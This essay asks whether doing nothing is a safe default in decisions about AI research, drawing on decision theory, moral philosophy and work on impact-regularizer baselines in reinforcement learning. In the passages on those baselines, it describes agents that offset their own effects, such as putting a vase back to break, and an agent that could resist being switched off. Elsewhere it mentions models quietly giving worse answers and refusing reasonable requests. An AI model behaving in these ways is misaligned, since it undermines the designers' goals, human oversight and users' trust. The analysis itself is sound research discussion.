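# Is Doing Nothing Always Possible and Always Safe? Inaction as a Baseline in Decisions That Affect AI Progress

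## The claim that one can always do nothing

In debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), the null action means refraining from something, such as publishing a result, building a system, joining a company, or releasing a model. This option matters because many people who work on AI also fear it. They think that systems far more capable than today's could escape human control and kill or disempower everyone, and they worry that their own work brings such systems closer. They often hear that nobody has to do this work, and that a person who refrains at least does no harm.

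Behind the advice is an argument that people assume more often than they write down:

1. Refraining is always an option.
2. Refraining leaves the world no worse.
3. So whoever is unsure whether an action helps should refrain.

This argument is stronger than it may look. Refraining takes no money, no skill and nobody's permission, so it seems open to anyone at any time. It also seems harmless, since the world has managed without the unpublished paper so far and presumably will continue to. Step 3 needs a further premise, because a gamble can be worth taking even when a harmless alternative exists. *Living a Christian Life*, a work of Catholic moral theology, contains that premise. If a person has at least one alternative that she is confident is acceptable, then doing the doubtful thing anyway means "running an unnecessary, and so unreasonable, risk". With that premise added, the argument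 is at full strength. The doubtful act might turn out fine, but the risk is unnecessary because one can always refrain.

The argument then depends on whether a safe alternative exists. In *On Doubtful Causes*, a chapter of his seventeenth-century treatise on war, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius recommended the safer side in doubtful and important matters, which for a ruler unsure of his cause meant staying out of the war. But he made an exception for a person who must do one of two things and has equal doubt about both. That person should choose whichever seems least unjust. A researcher who has doubts about both publishing and keeping quiet falls under this exception. The Prindle Institute (2022), an American ethics institute, similarly argues that putting off a decision under moral uncertainty can be as disastrous as deciding wrongly, and gives climate change as an example.

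Something close to the three steps appears among people who worry about AI. In *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*, Soares (2023) called pushing the frontier "highly anti-social" and told everyone who does it for its own sake, "I request you stop." An appeal from 2024 went further and asked researchers to stop publishing ideas about AI altogether. Grace (2022) observed in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that "don't actively speed up AI progress" was already a popular view in these circles when hardly anyone there would discuss actively slowing it down.

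Soares himself doesn't need step 3, though, because he already thinks that frontier work contributes to the destruction of everything he loves, and he asks people to stop for that reason. In a comment under his post, he exempted people who do alignment work and regretfully speed up capabilities on the side. The three-step argument is strongest in the cases he left out, where someone can't tell whether the work helps or hurts.

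### Why safety researchers face the question

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more. Safety research aims to make them behave as intended and do no serious harm. It includes alignment research, which aims to get a system to pursue the goals its makers had in mind. Safety research can also speed up capabilities as a by-product, an effect known as a capabilities externality, so someone worried about advancing capabilities may do so even if they work only on safety.

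*When is AI safety research harmful* distinguishes between capability as what a system can do and capability as how well people get what they want by using it. In the second sense, successful safety work raises capability almost by definition, because a system that does what its user wants is more useful. In the first sense, the overlap is less certain but still plausible. A program that learns human values from examples may need a very good model of human psychology, and building that model adds to what the system can do.

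Safety research can also speed up AI progress through the market. No one can sell a house-cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies. Safety researchers who fix that failure make the robot profitable, and the profit funds more powerful successors. Whether this is bad depends on whether safety comes in degrees or is all or nothing, and nobody knows which it is. If it comes in degrees, every bit of research reduces the harm, and *When is AI safety research harmful* counts the research as a gain. If it is all or nothing and the full problem is very hard, a modest amount of research may mostly lead companies to deploy systems that look safe but aren't.

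Conjecture, a company that does alignment research, expected some employees to come across ways to make AI more capable while looking for ways to align it, so it adopted an internal policy that labels each project secret, private or public. The label determines who may hear about the project.

People disagree about how large the overlap is in practice, including in the comments under Soares's request. One commenter argued that interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of AI models, produces debugging tools, and that such tools speed up any kind of engineering. Another asked for a single major advance that this research had decisively influenced, and estimated its side effect on AI capabilities at roughly zero. He also proposed measuring a model's general abilities and its safety before and after applying a technique to see which changes. A reply offered the paper "Hyena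 Hierarchy", which presents a model design intended to handle much longer inputs and cites interpretability work from the AI company Anthropic.

That example is suggestive at best, since authors cite plenty of work they didn't need. The proposed test is also incomplete, because it measures what a technique does to the model being studied but not what someone else builds after reading the paper. So a conscientious safety researcher can run every available test and still not know whether publishing will help.

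### Publish or withhold

Decision theory usually describes such a choice in terms of acts, states and outcomes. The acts are the options open to the person deciding, and the states are the ways the world might be that she doesn't control. Each pairing of an act with a state yields an outcome, and each outcome has a payoff, a number that represents how good or bad it is.

Suppose a researcher finds a method for detecting when a language model conceals information, and the same method happens to make training cheaper. She can publish the method or withhold it, which means sharing it with only a few people or with no one. The state that matters most is whether other people would independently find the method soon or late. The numbers in the table below are invented. Zero represents today's prospects of a safe outcome, positive numbers represent an improvement, and negative numbers represent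 a deterioration.

| | Others would find it soon | Others would find it late |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | +1 | −5 |
| Withhold | −3 | +1 |

The top row reflects a tension that Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Publishing AI research can help both people who would misuse it and people who build protections. If others were about to find the method anyway, publishing lets them train faster a few months sooner but gives every safety team a detector, for a small net gain. If others were years away, publishing gives them the method years sooner.

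The bottom row matters as much as the top one. If the researcher withholds the method and a competitor soon finds it, the competitor uses it to train larger models and may never notice that it detects concealment. AI progress then speeds up anyway, and the safety teams still lack the tool. If nobody else finds the method for years, withholding it delays the speed-up, but that benefit has to be weighed against what the safety teams lose without the tool.

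To compare the rows she needs the probability *p* that others would find the method soon. The expected value of an act is the average of its payoffs, weighted by the probabilities of the states:

EV(publish) = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−5) = 6*p* − 5

EV(withhold) = *p* × (−3) + (1 − *p*) × 1 = 1 − 4*p*

If *p* is 0.8, publishing has an expected payoff of −0.2 and withholding has one of −2.2, so she should publish. If *p* is 0.4 and the payoffs stay the same, publishing falls to −2.6 and withholding rises to −0.6, so she should withhold. The two acts are equally good at *p* = 0.6.

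In the first case, where *p* = 0.8, publishing makes the world slightly worse than it is today, but it is still the better choice because the world gets a good deal worse if she withholds. Someone who assumed that withholding preserves the present would have filled the bottom row with zeros, compared −0.2 with 0, and withheld. With those zeros, publishing would be the better choice only if *p* exceeded about 0.83, so anyone with a *p* between 0.6 and 0.83 would wrongly withhold, believing they were being careful.

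The bottom row can correctly contain zeros if the table uses a different baseline, which is the course of events against which one measures the effect of an action. The table currently uses today's prospects. An inaction baseline would instead be whatever would happen if the researcher did nothing (here, if she withheld). Switching to it means subtracting the withhold payoff from both entries in each column, so withholding becomes 0 and 0, and publishing becomes +4 and −6. The break-even probability is still 0.6, because the difference between the two payoffs in each column is the same. It's easy to confuse this with the mistake of writing in the zeros and leaving the publish row as it was.

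Step 2 of the argument relies on this. If the baseline is what would happen if she refrained, then refraining leaves the world no worse only because it is being compared with itself. That gives her no reason to refrain, since acting may leave the world better than that baseline. If the baseline is the world as it is today, step 2 is a substantive claim about the future, and it is false in the left-hand column of the table.

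She also can't observe which column she is in, because that depends on the counterfactual of whether others would have found the method soon had she kept quiet. If she publishes, she never finds out, and if she withholds, she may learn it years later, when someone else's paper appears or fails to appear. That makes *p* hard to estimate, and for most results it's the number that matters most.

A defender of refraining might fairly answer that expected value is the wrong rule when the stakes include extinction. *Six approaches to making ethical decisions in cases of uncertainty and risk*, a guide from the Markkula Center, an ethics center at Santa Clara University, recommends stricter standards in riskier situations. One very strict standard is to choose the act whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of publishing is −5 and the worst of withholding is −3, so this rule favors withholding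 whatever *p* is. But that result depends on the values in the bottom row. If the −3 were −7, because the method is the only working detector anybody has, the same cautious rule would favor publishing.

It's also not obvious that withholding a finding is the passive option, since a computer scientist who did what her colleagues do would publish it. Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018) described publishing as the default in computer science, even for findings that might lead to harm, and reported that experts who questioned this default were challenging decades-old principles.

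### Three kinds of restraint

The table has only one decision-maker. Much confusion about inaction comes from treating her choice, an agreement among companies, and a law as the same thing at different scales. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* (2023), an essay critical of individual withdrawal, distinguishes them by whom they affect. One person who refrains affects her own work. A voluntary agreement affects the organizations that join it, and if its purpose is to reduce AI risk, only organizations that already worry about that risk will join. A government's rule applies to everyone in its jurisdiction, including people who dismiss the worry.

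A lone researcher can choose a row of the table but cannot change *p*. An agreement or a law can change it, because if the other laboratories also hold back, "late" becomes more likely. Withholding then looks better for each of them than it did for her alone.

An example in Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* shows how much this can change a decision. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If one country builds it first, its leaders expect a 50% chance of extinction; if the rival builds it first, they expect 60%. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%. The same inaction, holding back, therefore raises the risk from 50% to 60% if the rival rushes and lowers it from 50% to 10% if the rival also holds back. Carlsmith made up the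 figures to show that the best move can depend on what the other side does.

So evidence about one kind of restraint doesn't settle questions about another. Grace lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down out of caution, which is a good answer to the claim that technology can't be stopped. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genetic material from different organisms, organized a moratorium on their own work and then guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. These are cases of a regulator with legal force and a field acting together, so they aren't evidence that a single vaccine researcher or geneticist would have slowed anything by choosing not to do the work.

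The inference fails in the other direction as well. Suppose someone proved that AI companies replace every engineer who resigns on principle within a week. That would be strong evidence against resignation as a way of slowing AI, but it wouldn't count against a law, because the law would bind the replacements too. It would be only slight evidence about an agreement among companies, whose success depends on which companies sign and whether they keep their word.

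Collective and individual restraint also carry different risks. Carlsmith's main worries are that restraint could concentrate power over AI in a few hands and that it could cede ground to authoritarian governments. Carlsmith notes that the first worry applies mostly to collective restraint, since somebody has to make sure that everyone complies. A company that slows down alone needs no enforcer, but it risks falling behind while its competitors continue to pose the danger it slowed down to avoid.

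## What counts as doing nothing

Step 1 of the argument for restraint, that refraining is always an option, is true in a trivial sense but often false in a substantive one. In the trivial sense, a person can decline to do any given thing, which follows from the meaning of "not". The argument needs the substantive sense, in which refraining has no effects, or at least none that anyone should worry about. Whether such an option exists depends on the situation. The driver of a moving car can always refrain from turning the wheel, but the car will keep moving and may crash.

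The American philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe*, called a choice forced when it leaves no third course and avoidable when it does. The choice between going out with an umbrella and going out without one is avoidable, because a person can stay at home, but the choice between accepting a truth and going without it is forced, because "there is no standing place outside of the alternative". James was defending religious faith against people who thought they could avoid the question by suspending judgment. He replied that leaving the question open is itself a decision and carries the same risk of missing the truth.

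Princeton University's *The Will to Believe*, a set of course notes on the essay, applies the idea to actions. A choice between doing X now and not doing X now is always forced, since declining amounts to choosing not to do X. So step 1 is less reassuring than it seems. "Publish today or don't" covers every possibility, so a researcher can certainly choose not to publish, but she can't avoid making the choice.

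James also noticed that some refusals are final. A person who turns down a unique chance to join a polar expedition loses the prize as surely as one who goes and fails. He contrasted such refusals with decisions that are reversible if they prove unwise. Only some ways of not publishing are easy to reverse.

### Four ways of not publishing

Suppose the researcher whose method detects concealment and makes training cheaper has decided not to publish it. She still has to choose whether to delete her files, keep them and say nothing, show them to a few colleagues, or leave the field. All four count as not publishing, and someone could describe any of them as doing nothing.

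Deleting the files releases the least information, but it's also the hardest choice to reverse. If safety teams need the detector next year, somebody will have to invent it again. By deleting the files, she loses option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Keeping them preserves that benefit, but files can leak, and rivals can learn from silence that something is being hidden, as they did when physicists in the West stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

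If she never stopped to think about it, she might show the method to her colleagues, because coworkers normally talk about their results. Showing them gets the detector to some of the people who need it, and any of them may pass it on. If she leaves the field, she also won't produce her next ten results, good or bad, and the files may stay on her employer's server, where someone else could find them.

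These differences can change the decision, so "don't publish" is too vague to be given a payoff. The earlier table gave withholding −3 if others would soon find the method. That number fits deletion, which leaves the safety teams without the detector. Suppose that sharing the method privately with those teams scores 0 in the same case, since they have the tool, and +1 if others would find it late. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented. The expected payoff of private sharing is then 1 − *p*, where *p* is still the probability that others would find the method soon. At *p* = 0.8, that is +0.2, compared with −0.2 for publishing and −2.2 for deletion. So she should publish if her only alternative is to delete the files, but not if she can share them privately.

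Refraining can also require effort. Suppose a co-author has already scheduled the paper for release on Monday. If the researcher stays in bed all weekend, the method becomes public. To stop the release, she has to write an email and probably have an argument. Anyone who recommends doing nothing has to say whether they mean staying inactive or keeping the method unpublished, because she can't do both.

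The same ambiguity arises for AI systems that answer questions. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, treat ChatGPT's stock reply that it isn't designed for a certain kind of conversation as a "noop", an action that does nothing. However, Anthropic's published guidelines for its model Claude list refusing a reasonable request because of very unlikely harms as a fault to avoid. They also distinguish declining openly from quietly giving a worse answer while implying that it is the best one possible. Both withhold help, but a user who receives an open refusal knows to look elsewhere.

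### Inaction as an engineering problem

Researchers who design artificial agents have had to define inaction exactly so they could use it in a formula. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A designer who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room also wants it not to break any vases on the way. She can't list everything it shouldn't break, so she might instead subtract points for changing the world more than the task requires. To do that, she has to choose a baseline to compare the changed world with.

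Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general formula that covers most such proposals. In slightly shortened notation it is:

R(s_t) = R_spec(s_t) − λ · d(s_t, b)

- s_t is the state of the world at time step t.
- R(s_t) is the total reward the agent receives in that state.
- R_spec(s_t) is the reward the designer specified, usually for doing the task.
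- b is the baseline, the state the world would be in under some default course of events.
- d is the deviation measure, a number for how far the actual state is from the baseline.
- λ (lambda) is a number, zero or greater, that sets how heavily deviations count against the task.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explains the role of λ with two examples. A robot can cross a room slightly faster by breaking a vase in its path, and a robot that makes an omelette has to break eggs. With a suitable λ, the penalty outweighs the small gain in speed but not the large reward for the omelette.

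The choice of d also matters. One simple measure is how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. Under this measure, any irreversible change gets the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which measures how much harder the agent has made it to reach each possible state, compared with the baseline, and averages this over all states.

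The baseline b is the formal counterpart of "doing nothing", and there are three common versions:

- The initial-state baseline is the state s_0 in which the agent started.
- The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had behaved as it did until the previous step and then done nothing instead of its last action.

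The two inaction baselines still depend on what counts as the agent doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues assume a special noop action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. In an earlier proposal, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein instead imagined that nobody had ever deployed the agent. Lindner and colleagues point out that these differ, since an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. A robot that stands still in a corridor is doing nothing in one sense, but people have to walk around it.

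Some artificial worlds don't have a noop. In the small test worlds of *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), the agent can only move left, right, up or down, and the closest it can come to inaction is to keep walking into a wall. The agent loses one point per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps, so an agent that does this for the whole episode can lose 100 points. In one of these worlds, an agent that reaches its goal after pushing a box into a corner gets 50 points for the goal and loses only 10 for the irreversible damage. Leike and colleagues accept that the motionless agent is safe in their worlds but may score lower than an unsafe agent that completes the task.

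For robots, even standing still needs a numerical definition. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026), a test of whether robot-control models refuse dangerous instructions, counts an output as doing nothing (a "noop") only if every movement value it checks is below a threshold. The main evaluation used a threshold of 0.01, and the researchers also tried values from 0.1 down to 0.0001. Ten families of models produced an unsafe action every time under the strict criterion. That is a poor result, but even a small twitch can count as an action, so the exact rate depends partly on the threshold.

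### What each baseline rewards

Krakovna and colleagues tested the initial-state baseline in a toy environment modeled on a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer, who eats it if it arrives. The agent's only task is to reach a certain square, which it can do equally fast whether or not it disturbs the dish. With the initial-state baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi is an irreversible change from the starting state and the agent would be penalized for it despite not causing it. The same baseline could give an agent a reason to stop anyone from changing anything.

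The inaction baseline removes this problem, because the customer would also have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing, but it creates another. Suppose the belt carries a vase instead of sushi, the vase will break if it reaches the end, and the agent is rewarded for taking it off. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken. An agent that saves the vase therefore keeps receiving a penalty for the difference, and it can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Researchers call this offsetting, which means undoing the effects of one's own earlier actions.

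An example with invented numbers shows how strong the incentive can be. The agent earns 5 points for taking the vase off the belt. If left alone, the vase breaks at step 3, and the episode lasts 12 steps. The agent loses 1 point at every step where the vase is whole in the actual world and broken in the baseline, or the other way around. An agent that takes the vase off at step 1 and keeps it safe, as the designer wanted, loses a point at each step from 3 to 12 and finishes with −5. If it instead puts the vase back so that it breaks at step 5, it loses points only at steps 3 and 4 and finishes with +3. An agent that never moves finishes with 0, which is also better than the score for keeping the vase safe.

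The stepwise baseline fixes this by penalizing each action once, when the agent takes it. To catch delayed effects, the designer can project two futures, one after the action and one after a noop, and assume in both that the agent does nothing further. Krakovna and colleagues call these projections inaction rollouts. In the vase example, the agent loses 1 point for taking the vase off the belt, because that changes whether it will eventually break, and another for putting it back, because that changes the outcome again. The agent now earns 4 points for keeping the vase safe, 3 for putting it back, and 0 for never moving.

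"Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability" reports experiments in which an agent using the stepwise baseline with relative reachability neither took the sushi nor put back the vase. The paper describes the test worlds as simplistic and says the method isn't a complete solution, since other bad incentives might exist.

The stepwise baseline has a problem when undoing an effect is the right thing to do. Lindner and colleagues take an example from later work by Krakovna, in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over and break a vase inside. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent loses points for the future broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't win them back. Under the simple measure from the conveyor belt example, the agent would even lose another point for closing the door, because that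 also changes what happens to the vase. The inaction baseline does better here. If the agent had never acted, the door would be shut and the vase whole, so closing the door brings the world back toward the baseline.

Lindner and colleagues explain the difference by the purpose of each effect. The agent takes the vase off the belt to keep it whole, so it shouldn't undo that effect, but it opens the door only to get to the shop, so it should close it afterwards. None of the three baselines contains this information. One proposed repair is to keep the inaction baseline and continue rewarding the agent while the task stays done, so that it would lose reward by putting the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no clear moment of completion, and that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other damage. An agent that collects reward for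 as long as it runs also has a reason to resist being switched off. They consider offsetting an unsolved problem.

Unlike in the cases so far, inaction is itself dangerous when the agent is driving on a highway. If it does nothing, the car will probably crash, so Lindner and colleagues conclude that inaction baselines are not always safe. The problem especially affects the stepwise baseline, which is set at every moment by what would happen if the driver let go of the wheel. The inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent took over from a human while the car was moving. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, warn that a stepwise baseline may predispose agents to inaction "precisely when safety demands that they act". In their example, an agent concludes that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive option.

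How bad this is depends on the rest of the formula. The task reward may favor arriving safely, and a designer can also restrict the penalty to changes for the worse. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) does this with a stepwise baseline, so steering away from a crash would incur no penalty. But it also lists as an advantage of that baseline that inaction is never penalized. Letting go of the wheel would then incur no penalty either, and only the task reward could give the agent a reason to steer. Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing inaction with a default policy that experts know to be safe, but add that designing one takes a lot of time and isn't always feasible.

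The last case is a world so sensitive that small causes have large and unpredictable effects. Naiff and Goel point out that lifting a finger can alter the weather, which can delay a conception by seconds, which changes who is born and eventually the course of history. If the baseline is the exact state that would have followed from inaction, nearly every action leads far from it. Unless λ is very small, the agent's best choice is then not to move, which Lindner and colleagues call an inaction incentive. If λ is small enough to let the agent move, the penalty may no longer prevent serious damage, because the formula doesn't distinguish a changed weather pattern from a harmful side effect.

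A more capable agent makes this worse, because it can foresee more of the differences. Describing the world more coarsely helps a little, but Lindner and colleagues note that even a coarse description can show the weather. Naiff and Goel describe tuning λ by starting with a very high value and lowering it until the agent begins to do its job. This works only if some values of λ make the agent useful without making it dangerous, and the designer may not notice when she has gone below them.

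SafeLife shows how hard it can be to say what would have happened without the agent. It is a set of game levels in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. Some levels also have random elements, so inaction in them doesn't lead to a single state. To measure side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley therefore compare 1,000 later states from a run with the agent to 1,000 from a run without it. When they compared two runs without the agent, the measured difference was still about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells.

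The table summarizes the behavior that each baseline encourages when λ is large enough to matter.

| Situation | Initial-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on the belt | Takes the dish from the customer | Leaves the dish alone | Leaves the dish alone |
| Vase on the belt | Saves the vase and keeps it safe | Saves the vase, then puts it back to break | Saves the vase and keeps it safe |
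| Door open in the wind | Closes the door | Closes the door | Has no reason to close the door |
| Car on the highway | Pays for all traffic that moves, whoever caused it | Treats a crash as the default if the car was moving when the agent took over | Treats a crash as the default at every moment |
| Chaotic surroundings | Pays for every natural change | Pays for nearly every action | Pays for nearly every action |

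None of the three definitions in the table is acceptable in every example. This doesn't prove that a good baseline is impossible, since the definitions are simple and the examples are toys. But the failures come from questions that any definition has to answer, such as when the inaction begins and which effects people care about. If an option without effects existed in general, it should have been easy for researchers to define one in small worlds where they set every rule.

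### Inaction as a standard for judging harm

A baseline can also be a standard for judging an agent's performance without being part of its reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses as its baseline the value people can expect if nobody deploys the agent, written V∅. Performance below V∅ is harmful, but this includes minor harm, such as a robot knocking over a vase, so the paper uses a second value to define when harm becomes a catastrophe.

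That second value, V⊥, is what people can expect from a course of events that has nothing to do with their preferences. In the building game Minecraft, it would be the value of a world filled with random blocks in place of the city a player has spent years on. For any number η (eta) between 0 and 1, a performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ η · V⊥ + (1 − η) · V∅

At η = 0, performance is no better than the baseline, and at η = 1, the agent has eliminated the baseline's entire advantage over a random world.

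Marklund and colleagues calculate both values for a small grid in which people gradually move things toward a state they like. V⊥ is 0 and V∅ is about 7.8. About 4.1 of that 7.8 comes from how good the present state already is, and about 3.7 comes from the improvements people would go on to make without the agent. An agent that froze this world in its present state would therefore score 4.1, which is 47% of the way from the baseline to the random world, even though nothing in it got worse. Here, keeping the world as it is would be quite destructive, unlike staying out of it, because it would stop people from making those improvements.

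Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline can be bad if the present state is poor and human activity tends to make it worse, but they call such cases contrived. Many people who worry about AI would disagree, because they expect competing companies to build dangerous systems whether or not any particular researcher takes part. If they are right, the outcome without that researcher would be terrible anyway, and doing no worse than that is a low standard. Leike and colleagues made the same point about artificial agents, writing that an inaction baseline is a problem when the default outcome is undesirable.

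An action can also be compared with something other than inaction. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an action's harm relative to a reference action, which the designer either specifies in advance or takes from an existing policy. Surgery for an early-stage patient might count as harmful compared with a less invasive treatment but beneficial compared with no treatment. Marklund and colleagues mention another possible baseline, proposed by Vanessa Kosoy, in which the agent always hands the decision to a human. A researcher who gives her result to someone else and lets them decide is using a version of this baseline.

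### "Had I never entered" and "if I stop today"

None of these papers applies its baselines to human careers, so the following is an inference from them. A person who wonders whether their work in AI does harm can compare it with never having entered the field or with stopping today. Never having entered corresponds to the inaction baseline, in which the agent does nothing from the beginning. Stopping today resembles the stepwise baseline, but it more closely matches a related one that Naiff and Goel call the future inaction baseline, in which the agent takes no further actions.

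Ana and Ben are two imaginary engineers. Ana spent her early career on a training method that sped up the whole field, and she now runs a team that tests models for dangerous behavior. Ben invented a widely used safety test years ago and now works on making training faster. The table below uses invented scores from 0 to 100 for how well things turn out, and the differences between them are far larger than one engineer would make.

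| | Carries on | Stops today | Never entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Ben | 40 | 50 | 30 |

Changing the baseline reverses the verdict on both Ana and Ben. Compared with never having entered, Ana's career has done 10 points of harm and Ben's has done 10 points of good. Compared with stopping today, Ana does 10 points of good by carrying on and Ben does 10 points of harm.

Only the first two columns matter for the decision about whether to quit, because neither Ana nor Ben can choose the third any more. Ana should stay and Ben should leave. If Ana resigns out of guilt about her training method, everyone will still have the method, and the tests will stop. The third column is useful for other questions, such as whether she owes anybody something, or what she should tell a student who wants to follow her. The two baselines are the same for the student, who can still choose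 never to enter the field. But the field has changed since Ana joined it, so her record is only weak evidence of how the student would affect it.

People can also go wrong by turning either baseline into a rule. Someone who tries to leave the world as if they had never been there has a reason to undo even their good work, like the agent that puts the vase back. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing an old change can do severe harm, because other people may have made decisions that depend on it. If Ben withdrew his safety test, the laboratories that relied on it would be worse off than if they had built their own tests years ago.

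Someone whose rule is to do no further harm from today has the opposite problem. Ana's training method may still be spreading in ways she could limit, for example by persuading her employer to restrict the latest code. Doing nothing about it makes nothing worse than it would be if she stopped today, so the rule doesn't require her to act. Likewise, it gives the shopping agent no reason to close the door. Someone who simply compares outcomes would favor restricting the code, since that leads to a better outcome. Lindner and colleagues' discussion of purposes is useful here too. The faster training from a safety project is usually a by-product, like the open door, and people can try to limit it without undoing the safety work.

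Stopping immediately can also be dangerous, like letting go of a steering wheel. If Ana resigns suddenly while her team is halfway through testing a model that her company is about to release, nobody may finish the tests. She could instead train a successor and leave in three months, which is more like pulling over and still takes a good deal of steering. Similarly, a company that pauses training has to keep guarding the models it already has.

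Someone who can choose the baseline can choose one that makes their action look good. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes pricing the risks of AI agents' actions as an insurer might. It compares each action with a safe default, defined as the available action that serves the same intent while committing the agent to as little as possible in the outside world. The default still has effects. A contract fixes it before the operator sees the price, so the operator can't pick whichever default makes the action look cheapest. Ana and Ben aren't bound by such a contract. Ben can justify keeping a well-paid job, without saying anything false, by choosing as his baseline a world that never had his safety test.

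## Arguments for treating inaction as the default

An independent reason to treat inaction as the default would make it harder for Ben to pick a flattering baseline. Anyone arguing for restraint also needs such a reason, because refraining can itself do harm. Moral philosophy, economics and the study of the distant future each offer a possible reason.

### Doing harm and allowing it

William Saunders resigned from OpenAI after three years on teams preparing for AI systems smarter than most humans. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he asks which rules would have served a physicist who joined the atomic bomb project in the 1940s. When a decision might end in disaster, he writes, "I fear more the costs of action, rather than the costs of inaction", and he thinks this is the right attitude toward irrecoverable failures. He therefore wants overwhelming evidence before anyone imposes a serious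 risk on others. Benefits 1.1 times the harms wouldn't be enough, but benefits ten times the harms might be, if the estimate is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten. He thinks that for an employee who can't uphold such principles at work, "the safest default option is to just leave".

Irreversibility can't justify this asymmetry by itself, because failing to act can be irreversible too. Saunders mentions Albert Einstein, who helped warn President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb was possible and later said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build one. But Einstein didn't know that, and a German bomb would have been at least as hard to undo as an American one.

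A moral difference between causing harm and letting it happen would justify the asymmetry. According to the doctrine of doing and allowing, reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing equally serious harm. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, illustrate it with a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot. A driver is hurrying to save five people from the tide, and the only quick path is so narrow that she would have to run over someone walking on it. Most people think she must stop, even though the five will drown. Driving on would also actively save five people, so the doctrine needs a second principle that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to benefit them.

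A simple way to model both claims is to give extra weight to any death that a person causes. If the weight is ten, running over the walker counts as −10 and letting the five drown counts as −5, so the driver should stop. Saunders's demand that benefits be ten times as large as harms has the same form.

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that anyone who accepts both claims should try to do as little as possible with their life. They consider this absurd, and they offer the argument as a reason to give something up. It goes like this:

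1. As with the lifted finger, almost any act can change who will be born. A drive to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day, and milliseconds can decide which sperm fertilizes the egg.
2. The people who exist because of the drive go on to affect others. Some will cause fatal car crashes that would not otherwise have happened, and some will take the place of people who would have caused crashes. The number of deaths caused and averted grows over time, perhaps into the millions.
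3. The driver has no reason to expect more of these deaths from going out than from staying at home.
4. If she goes out, she causes the deaths and the rescues. If she stays at home, she merely allows whatever happens.
5. A death she causes counts for more than a death she allows, while a rescue counts about the same either way. So the unforeseeable effects give her a reason to stay at home, and they are too large for the groceries to outweigh.

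Suppose, with invented numbers, that either choice leads to 1,000 unforeseeable deaths and 1,000 unforeseeable rescues. If deaths that result from going out are given a weight of ten, going out scores −10,000 + 1,000 = −9,000, and staying at home scores −1,000 + 1,000 = 0. A milder doctrine with a weight of 1.1 still gives −100 for going out, which far outweighs the benefit of buying milk. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the driver to someone who gets a dollar for rolling enchanted dice that will either kill a person or save one.

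The argument applies equally to restraint that takes effort. Resigning from a laboratory or writing an email to stop the release of a paper also changes who meets whom and when, so a strict constraint against causing harm would forbid both.

One response is to ignore effects that nobody could foresee, as the philosopher James Lenman recommends. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that no fixed probability can separate the foreseeable from the unforeseeable. Someone might ignore a tiny chance that pressing a button will kill one person, but should reconsider on learning that it might kill a million. This is a good objection to a fixed cutoff, but a weaker one to limiting the doctrine to harms that the evidence makes more likely under one option than the other, which is probably how most people already understand the doctrine.

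Other replies try to show that the driver doesn't do the distant harm. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* appeals to a narrower idea of causing, under which a woman's schoolteacher did not cause her child's birth, even if the child would not exist without the teacher. MacAskill and Mogensen consider a related proposal, that people don't do harm when it comes about through someone else's free choice. Their counterexample is an arms trader who could sell weapons to a brutal dictatorship and knows that a competitor will make the sale if he doesn't. It seems clear that he should refuse, although his refusal saves nobody.

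The arms trader example is also the doctrine's best support for people like Soares, who are convinced that frontier AI work contributes to catastrophe. If they are right, an engineer has a reason not to do that work even if somebody else certainly would. But the case in doubt was that of the researcher whose method both detects concealment and makes training cheaper. The trader knows what the weapons are for, while she has no comparable knowledge of how her method will be used.

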